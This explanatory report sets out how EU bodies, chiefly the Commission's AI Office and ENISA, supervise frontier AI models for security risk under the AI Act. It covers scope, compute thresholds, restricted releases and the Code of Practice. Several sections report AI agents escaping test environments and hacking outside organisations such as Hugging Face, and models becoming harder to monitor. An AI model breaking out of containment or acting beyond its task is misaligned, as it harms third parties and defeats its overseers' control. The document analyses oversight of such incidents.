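# How the European Commission and ENISA monitor frontier AI models for security risk

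## The EU bodies involved and the security risks they watch for

The European Union regulates the developers of the most capable AI models through one law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests some of the same models and advises on the threats they create, but the Act gives it no power to give developers orders.

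The models supervised under the Act are called general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines them as models that are trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Early application of the AI Act*). Self-supervision means that the model learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling each example. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

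The AI Act distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-5, and an AI system that runs on it, such as the chat service ChatGPT. This distinction determines which authority is in charge and what that authority may do.

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk. A provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. A model falls into this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has reached that level if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. "Frontier model" is a looser term with no legal force under the Act. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, uses the term for the most advanced models available or under development.

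### Four kinds of security risk

Systemic risk includes many non-security harms, such as harm to democratic processes. Four dangers are relevant to security, and each requires different evidence.

The Commission's plan warns that people can misuse advanced models to find vulnerabilities, automate attacks and increase their scale and speed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*. An intrusion usually involves finding a flaw in some software, writing code that exploits it, then moving from the first machine to the ones that hold something of value. Each step used to take a skilled person's time, so a model that performs them lets a small group attack many targets at once. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws before they can repair them, so a supervisor cannot simply require that models lack it and has to consider who gets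 access and under what safeguards.

Thieves may also steal the model itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run it on their own hardware without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. They can also retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Theft therefore makes the other dangers worse, and no developer can recall a stolen copy. Assessors need to examine the developer's computer security to judge this risk, because they can't detect it by questioning the model. Article 55 of the Act therefore separately requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

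Another risk is that a model acts outside its instructions, often called loss of control. Developers now run models as agents that execute commands, browse the web and write code over many steps with little human attention. An agent pursuing a goal can take steps that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Commission's enforcement powers began only days later (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has since warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

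To the victim, an incident like this looks much like an ordinary cyberattack, because the logs show an intrusion whether a criminal directed the model or the model exceeded its task. Telling which happened requires the instructions and the record of the agent's actions, which the developer usually holds. It is therefore a bad sign that, as Uuk also relates, the Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

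Help with chemical or biological weapons is the hardest of these dangers to measure. Much of the relevant science is public, but would-be attackers tend to lack the experience to choose between methods, obtain materials and work out why a step failed. A model that answers such questions well could make up for part of that lack. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages ahead of its articles, describe this as lowering the barriers to entry. Testing a model's answers can show whether they are correct, but not whether a novice could use them to succeed in a laboratory. This is also the risk furthest from ENISA's expertise, so at EU level the work falls on the AI Office and the specialists it can call on.

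### Who does what

**The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the Act's rules on models.** Article 88, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024. Because the office is not a separate agency, any formal measure against a developer is legally the Commission's own.

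ENISA's mandate comes from the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 (Regulation (EU) 2019/881), which tasks it with advising on policy, helping member states build up their defences, supporting cooperation during large incidents and preparing certification schemes. The AI Act adds little beyond a permanent seat on an advisory body. Because the Commission's powers over models are exclusive, ENISA cannot demand documents, require access or impose fines. It can test models that are publicly available or whose developers grant it access. If it finds something alarming, the AI Office decides whether to act.

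The July 2026 action plan gave ENISA more tasks but no legal authority over companies, which a policy document cannot grant. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to develop a secure testing platform for AI with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026. ENISA will also help the Commission define the terms of European organisations' access to such capabilities, and issue guidance on AI-powered threats.

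The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house scientific service. It began as a nuclear research centre under Article 8 of the Euratom Treaty and now does technical work across most EU policies. It can build tests and interpret results for the AI Office, but it has no supervisory role.

CERT-EU protects the networks of the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies under Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841. It does not evaluate frontier models. But if an attacker using such a model, or an AI agent acting on its own, broke into one of these networks, CERT-EU would help contain the damage and might well hold the first independent evidence of what happened.

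Of the advisory bodies, the scientific panel matters most for this subject. The Commission selects its members for their expertise in AI, and they advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. The AI Board is broader and more political, with one representative per member state and the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. Marcelin describes its role as advising and coordinating. The Advisory Forum includes members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. It held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, so it is unlikely to have shaped much of the AI Office's enforcement work yet. Uuk reports that at that meeting members elected co-chairs, adopted rules of procedure and heard from the AI Office about its enforcement work.

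National authorities mostly supervise AI systems rather than models, but Article 88 lets a national market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this to carry out its own tasks. Many countries were slow to set these authorities up. The deadline for naming them was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, by Marcelin's count. Researchers cited in the same briefing worry about uneven enforcement across the EU. This is less of a concern for frontier models, because the Commission can act without waiting for a national authority. However, a country without a working authority is less likely to alert the Commission to a problem.

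| Body | Power over a frontier model | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, through the AI Office | Supervises and enforces: information, evaluations, restrictions, fines | AI Act, Articles 64, 88–94 and 101 |
| ENISA | Advises, coordinates and tests; no enforcement power | Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881 |
| CERT-EU | None; protects the EU institutions' own systems | Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 |
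| Joint Research Centre | None; scientific support inside the Commission | Euratom Treaty, Article 8 (origin) |
| Scientific panel | Advises; can send a qualified alert | AI Act, Articles 68 and 90 |
| AI Board | Advises and coordinates member states | AI Act, Articles 65 and 66 |
| Advisory Forum | Advises | AI Act, Article 67 |
| National authorities | Can ask the Commission to act; supervise most AI systems themselves | AI Act, Articles 70, 74 and 88(2) |

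### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The amendments widened the AI Office's remit over AI systems, but not over models. The Commission already had sole charge of models, and the amendments did not change its powers over them, which are set out in Articles 88 to 94.

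The new Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also covers AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. These changes took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office is now responsible for ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI model inside it. If an unrelated firm builds a recruitment tool on that model, a national authority remains responsible for the tool. The AI Office's exclusive competence has exceptions even when one company developed both the system and the model, including systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

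Under the new remit, Article 75a allows officials to enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The European Parliament and Council granted these powers for supervising AI systems, not models, and limited inspections to premises in the EU, while most frontier developers train their models elsewhere. Inspectors looking into a chat service might still find documents about the model behind it. The article restricts the use of what they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation". Since the same regulation contains the rules on models, that wording seems to allow the AI Office to use such documents in a case about the model, though no court has yet ruled on this.

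### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, in which three dates matter for models:

- **2 August 2025.** Providers' duties began, for any general-purpose model that came onto the EU market from that day on.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained its powers to enforce those duties, including the power to fine.
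- **2 August 2027.** Providers must have brought their older models, those already on the market before 2 August 2025, into line.

For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission had no formal means of enforcing. It can now enforce them for newer models, and a model first released in 2026 gets no transition period. The Omnibus postponed a large part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for models.

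### No licence before release

Unlike a new medicine, a frontier model does not need authorisation before it is released in the EU. The Brussels Times correctly writes that under the AI Act advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market, but it leaves out that the provider does the evaluating. Article 55 requires the provider to test its own systemic-risk model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks it finds. The provider then decides whether to release the model.

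The Commission may evaluate an AI model, but nothing obliges it to. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can use this power even before release, though how far the power reaches at that stage is a question about the scope of the Act. If the Commission does not examine a model, that does not mean it has approved it. Signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to meet the Act's duties, does not certify compliance either. According to the Omnibus's recitals, such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

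Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office is responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, through independent testing bodies. This is the closest thing to licensing in its remit, and it applies only where the Act requires an outside assessment. Because the office has no competence over regulated products such as medical devices, the systems covered are essentially biometric ones, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. The models underlying these systems do not go through an equivalent assessment.

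In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with researchers including Stuart Russell, criticised this reliance on the provider. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They are campaigners, but they describe the law accurately on this point. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim, such as how much compute they used and what their evaluations found, rather than require a licence. Until the Commission verifies those claims for a particular model, the provider itself judges whether the model is safe enough to release in Europe.

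## Deciding whether a model and an activity are covered

The AI Office has powers only over the models and activities that the AI Act covers, so each case begins with deciding whether the Act applies. It clearly applies to a frontier model sold across Europe through a chat service. Two kinds of case proved much harder in 2026: those where a developer gives a dangerous model only to a few chosen partners, and those where a model does harm while its developer is still testing it.

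### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", handle a wide range of tasks, and be easy to integrate into many other products. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. That exception matters when a model does damage during a test.

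The Act does not define "significant generality". The main aid to interpreting it is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under their rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs, elementary calculations such as multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* about the guidelines, 10^23 FLOPs is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large training dataset.

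A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does only a few things well. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) cites the guidelines' examples, which include chess models, weather models and a model that generates song lyrics but can do little else. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is versatile enough.

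The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently will probably have to defend its reading in court.

### Training compute and the threshold for systemic risk

The extra duties for systemic risk apply to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the Commission keeps broad discretion in judging what matches them, since the most advanced models change from year to year. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page also sets a firmer test, under which a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its cumulative training compute (the total number of calculations used to train it) exceeds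 10^25 FLOP.

A common way to estimate that number is to multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for those models the formula includes only these active parameters.

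| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Presumed to pose systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 25 trillion | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last two rows show that more training data alone can push a mid-sized model over the compute threshold. An official therefore can't classify a model from its size alone, and developers often don't disclose how many tokens they trained it on. The Act also counts cumulative compute, so an estimate based on the main training run is too low if the developer then did a lot of further training, for example by letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success.

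The AI Office can check a developer's reported compute against its hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for a month, perform about 10^25 operations in total. If a developer reports a figure well below the threshold but kept a cluster of that size busy for three months, the AI Office has good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

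### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, when its model has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks start when the model meets that condition or when it becomes known that it will. Developers can usually tell beforehand that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, because they reserve chips and plan large training runs well in advance. Recital 112, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, gives this planning as the reason the early deadline matters for the compute threshold. Notification can therefore be due while the model is still in training.

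The duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, and compute is only one kind of evidence for them. A provider whose model matches the most capable models must notify the Commission even if training used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the Commission might never learn of the model if the provider did not report it. If the Commission finds a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model on its own initiative.

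A provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. It might show, for instance, that a wasteful training run produced a model much less capable than the leading ones. The burden of proof is on the provider. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the compute threshold, even while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only once the provider hears of the decision.

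The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
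- its reach in the EU, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access

If the 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP turned out, given good tools, to exploit software flaws as well as the largest models do, the Commission could designate it on that basis. But the Commission would first have to discover this ability through its own tests, the panel's work or published research, because the model is below the compute threshold at which providers must notify the Commission.

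A designated provider must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, and the request must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Systemic-risk status matters particularly for open models. A free and open-source licence can exempt a provider from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, but the European Commission confirms that these exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

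### Companies that modify someone else's model

A company that retrains another firm's model can itself become a provider under the Act. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 300-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

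A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it instead compares the compute used for its modification with a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model is responsible only for its modification, so it has to document, for instance, what it changed and which new data it used.

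Very few companies come near these amounts. When the AI Office drafted the guidelines in 2025, it assumed that no existing modification was large enough to make a company the provider of a systemic-risk model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The one-third test measures compute, which is the wrong quantity for judging security risk. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, yet it can raise the risk far more than a compute-heavy retraining for legal drafting would. The Commission could still depart from its own rule of thumb and treat whoever removes the refusals as a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk.

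Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, and that anything the original developer later does to its model is part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer further trains a model already on the EU market, the new version may therefore count as the same model, and so as already on the market. This affects both of the disputed cases below.

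### What compute misses

Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before a model exists, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods give more capability for the same amount of compute, and the think tank CEPS observes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories can produce open models near the frontier at a fraction of US compute costs. Article 51 of the Act obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Until it does, capable models that fall below the thresholds can be covered only by designation.

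Designation cannot fill every gap, because it applies only to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues illustrate this with ESM3, a family of biology models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters whatever is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature and to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

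The same ability could help someone develop a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide such an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. So it's uncertain how much harm would come from leaving ESM3 unregulated, but whether the Act covers it is a separate question.

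The Act's text leaves it unclear whether ESM3, a biology model, is covered. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained at scale on large amounts of data, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model, which suggests that lawmakers had biology models in mind. But the guidelines' rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason in ways that other types of output do not. ESM3 does not read or write human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

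Qureshi and colleagues chose the smallest version, which anyone can download, because a malicious user could most easily copy it. They put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guidelines' threshold for general-purpose models, but that figure needs correcting. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, unless the developers trained on the data some 165 times. The published figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the open version fails the compute criterion as well as the language one, which makes the gap wider.

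The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation, since its guidelines are not binding and leave room for judgement in each case. But if the Commission suddenly changed its approach, EvolutionaryScale would have a good defence in court because it had relied on the Commission's own published examples.

### Models released only to selected partners

Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too good at hacking to release publicly. According to CEPS, the company first shared the model with a few large organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and then, after some weeks of talks, with ENISA. Whether such a limited release brings a model under the Act depends on what "placing on the market" means.

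The Act covers providers wherever they have their headquarters, but only if they place a model on the EU market. Article 3(9) defines that as making the model available there for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making it available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Neither definition sets a minimum number of customers or requires that the public can buy the model, so a private contract with one firm in Munich would be enough. The European Commission counts every usual channel, including downloads, cloud services and APIs, which let other companies' software use a model.

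A developer that wants to stay outside the Act will therefore argue that it has not supplied the EU market. It chose each partner individually, most of them are American, and it could forbid them by contract to use the model in Europe. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, supports this argument, because under it a supply counts only if the product is intended for end use in the Union. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, quotes the passage. For example, an engineer in Seattle who uses the model to search for flaws in her company's code is using it in Seattle, even if the repaired software later runs in Europe.

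The developer can also argue that lawmakers expressly covered AI by its effects in Europe where they intended to. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and users of AI *systems* abroad if the output is used in the EU, but it doesn't mention models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) interprets the provision as covering general-purpose models too, but the wording favours the developer's reading.

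The Commission's best argument for coverage is that partners such as Amazon and Apple have offices and engineers in the EU. If the developer's terms allow even one team there to use the model, the developer has arguably made it available in the Union. ENISA's own access is weaker evidence, because letting a public agency test a model is not clearly a commercial supply.

A contractual ban on European use would not necessarily keep the model outside the Act either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market when a partner builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The original developer is then the provider, unless it explicitly excluded EU use. In that case the partner becomes the provider and takes on the duties, even though it knows much less about how the model was trained. This rule would not help the Commission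 if a partner only uses the model to search for flaws, because the model is then not part of anything the partner sells.

A developer's own use of a model may also count as placing it on the market. According to the Commission's FAQ, this happens when a provider uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. The Act's recitals make an exception for purely internal use, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes systemic-risk models from that exception, based on Recital 97. On this reading, a developer that relied on a withheld model to run a chat service for European customers would already have placed the model on the market. The argument is ambitious, because recitals can help interpret a regulation's articles but cannot extend them, and no customer would ever have used the model.

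A later public release can make the dispute irrelevant. CEPS describes Fable 5, which Anthropic later released to the public, as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If Anthropic made Fable 5 by adding safeguards to the same trained model and offered it in the EU, the guidelines' account of a model's lifecycle suggests that the underlying model is on the market, regardless of who can use the unrestricted version. The legal doubt is therefore greatest for models that are never released to the public, which are likely to include those their developers consider most dangerous.

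### Harm done during laboratory tests

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during separate tests. The AI Office has since asked both companies for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests.

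The difficulty comes from Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model is placed on the market or put into service (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*). The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers must still obey other EU law while they test.

**The case against coverage** rests on the Act's plain wording. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

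The structure of the Act supports him. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes pre-market testing twice, in Article 2(8) and in the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also applies the exclusion to product-oriented testing, so a company keeps the exclusion even if it plans to sell the model. The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission little, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition does not cover an agent that breaks out of a simulated network and into a real company.

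The argument that the Act covers development starts with Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Lawmakers would have had little reason to include the word "development" if nothing that happens at that stage could ever concern the Commission. The duty to notify can also fall due during training, so the Act can apply to a model before it goes on sale.

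The Code of Practice goes further. Pistillo points out that it commits signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A voluntary code can't widen the scope of a regulation, but signatories would find it awkward to claim that nobody expected them to manage risk during development.

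To the argument from Article 55, lawyers who agree with Scannell can reasonably reply that some risks in a released model originate in its development, such as a hidden flaw caused by manipulated training data. The provider has to look for those risks, so the word "development" has a purpose even if the Act doesn't cover the tests themselves.

The Commission does not claim authority over laboratories as such. An official told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted the Hugging Face attack as such a case because the company operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

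The comparison leaves a gap in the legal argument. If the Act begins to apply at the moment of escape, it can readily govern what the company does next, such as reporting the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, though future ones may not be. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but that doesn't show that they had to.

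Punishing a company for weak containment is a different matter, because the company made its mistakes before the escape, during the phase that the official says the Commission won't police. The Commission does still ask about containment. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a speech in which Virkkunen said that the Commission's requests for information cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

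Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes only activity before a model is placed on the market. If the agent being tested ran on a model that European customers could already use, the exclusion does not cover the test. The same may be true if it ran on a further-trained version of such a model, since the guidelines treat the developer's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle. Developers often test models after release, so the Commission could use this argument to bring many laboratory incidents under the Act. The argument would not help with an entirely new model.

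Apollo Research offers another route for new models. It reads Article 2(8) as applying only until a model is first deployed, even internally. Companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. On this view, if a company's staff already relied on a model for daily work when it escaped from a separate test, the development phase would have ended. However, Article 3(11) refers to putting an AI system into service for own use "in the Union", and it does not mention models. A developer that uses its model only in California falls outside that wording, and Pistillo himself calls the coverage of internal deployment an open question.

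Another approach leaves Article 2(8) intact. Once a provider places the new model on the EU market, Article 55 applies in full, and the Commission can ask how the provider handled risks that arose during development, including an escape. This approach fits the text well and would give developers a reason to contain their tests properly. But it works only after release, so it doesn't cover a model that the developer abandons or keeps out of Europe.

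Gardhouse and colleagues trace problems of this kind to an assumption built into the Act, that a model has clear boundaries at deployment and stays much the same afterwards. An agent that can act on other people's computers before anyone has deployed it does not fit that assumption. The Commission could set out its interpretation in a formal decision, which the company could challenge before the EU's General Court and, on appeal, the Court of Justice. Between them, the restricted releases and the laboratory incidents would require the judges to settle at least these points:

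- whether limited supply to partners with operations in the EU makes a model available on the EU market, and whether a contractual ban on European use prevents that
- whether a developer's new version of a marketed model is the same model for the purposes of Article 2(8)
- whether an agent's actions on outside computers are still part of a "testing activity"
- whether Article 55 imposes any duty on a developer before release or only allows the Commission to look back afterwards

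The last point matters most for security because it determines whether the Commission can require better containment before an agent escapes. Even with a clear ruling, the AI Office would need to know which trained model the agent ran on, which earlier model that one came from, who was already using it, and when anyone in the EU first had access. Hugging Face's logs can show what the agent did to its servers, but this information is only in OpenAI's records.

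## Reading what the developer must hand over

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives every provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording, and document its attempts to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
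- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion

The article does not specify how thoroughly a provider must test or how much risk is too much. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap. Its Safety and Security chapter, which these independent experts drafted, turns the four duties into ten commitments and two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how a company assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. The Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. An assessor needs to read them together, because the Framework contains the company's own rules and the Model Report shows whether the company followed them.

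### The two documents and their deadlines

The Framework describes how the provider assesses each risk, which results would lead to stronger safeguards, and who is responsible for what. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses itself, for example after a certain amount of training or before giving more users access.

The Framework also contains forecasts. For each risk with defined levels, the provider estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The AI Office can plan its work around these dates and later compare them with what happened. If a provider's models keep reaching new levels a year earlier than forecast, the provider probably understands them less well than it claims.

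The Code sets these deadlines, in which "confirmed" means that the document has passed the company's own approval process:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Provider confirms the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| AI Office receives the Framework or an update | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Provider reassesses the Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to doubt it |
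| AI Office receives the Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
| Provider updates the Model Report after deliberately changing the model, if the change triggers an update | Before it releases the change |
| Provider updates the reports on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model |
| AI Office receives an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation |

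Suppose a developer learned on 1 March 2026 that a training run would pass the compute threshold, and released the model on 1 September. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and, if it did so that day, confirm its Framework by 12 April. The Model Report, which contains the test results, would not be due until 1 September.

If the AI Office believed the developer was acting in good faith, the developer could submit the full report as late as 22 September. Until then, it would have to provide an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The interim version does not have to include the detailed test results or the external evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore not see most of the evidence until people are already using the model.

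The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except that a provider may black out parts of a Model Report if national security law requires it. For an American developer, those redactions could cover the results of the most sensitive cyber or weapons tests, so an assessor should ask which law requires each one.

### Cyber offence: scenarios and tests

Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. Gardhouse and colleagues call these a mandatory floor because providers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

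The assessment starts with scenarios of how the harm could happen. A useful scenario specifies an attacker, a target and the steps between them. For example, a criminal group with ordinary programming skills uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write code that exploits it and spread through the hospital's network. **An assessor should ask which of these steps the group could not manage without the model.** A scenario that only repeats the Code's definition of cyber offence is weak because nobody can design a test from it. After the incidents of summer 2026, a file that covers only human attackers is also incomplete.

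The provider must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the estimate can be a simple label such as "moderate", so two companies may use the same word for very different risks.

Next, the provider tests whether the model can carry out the steps in the scenario. The results depend heavily on the testers' effort. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed once it can run code, look up documentation and try again. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. Under the Code, the provider's elicitation must at least match what the attackers in its scenarios could achieve, and the tests must reflect the tools the model will have when in use.

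Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance that an attack succeeds. If a model completes an attack in 10 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65 per cent over ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10) and about 96 per cent over 30. A report that gives only the 10 per cent figure therefore understates the threat from an attacker who can easily retry.

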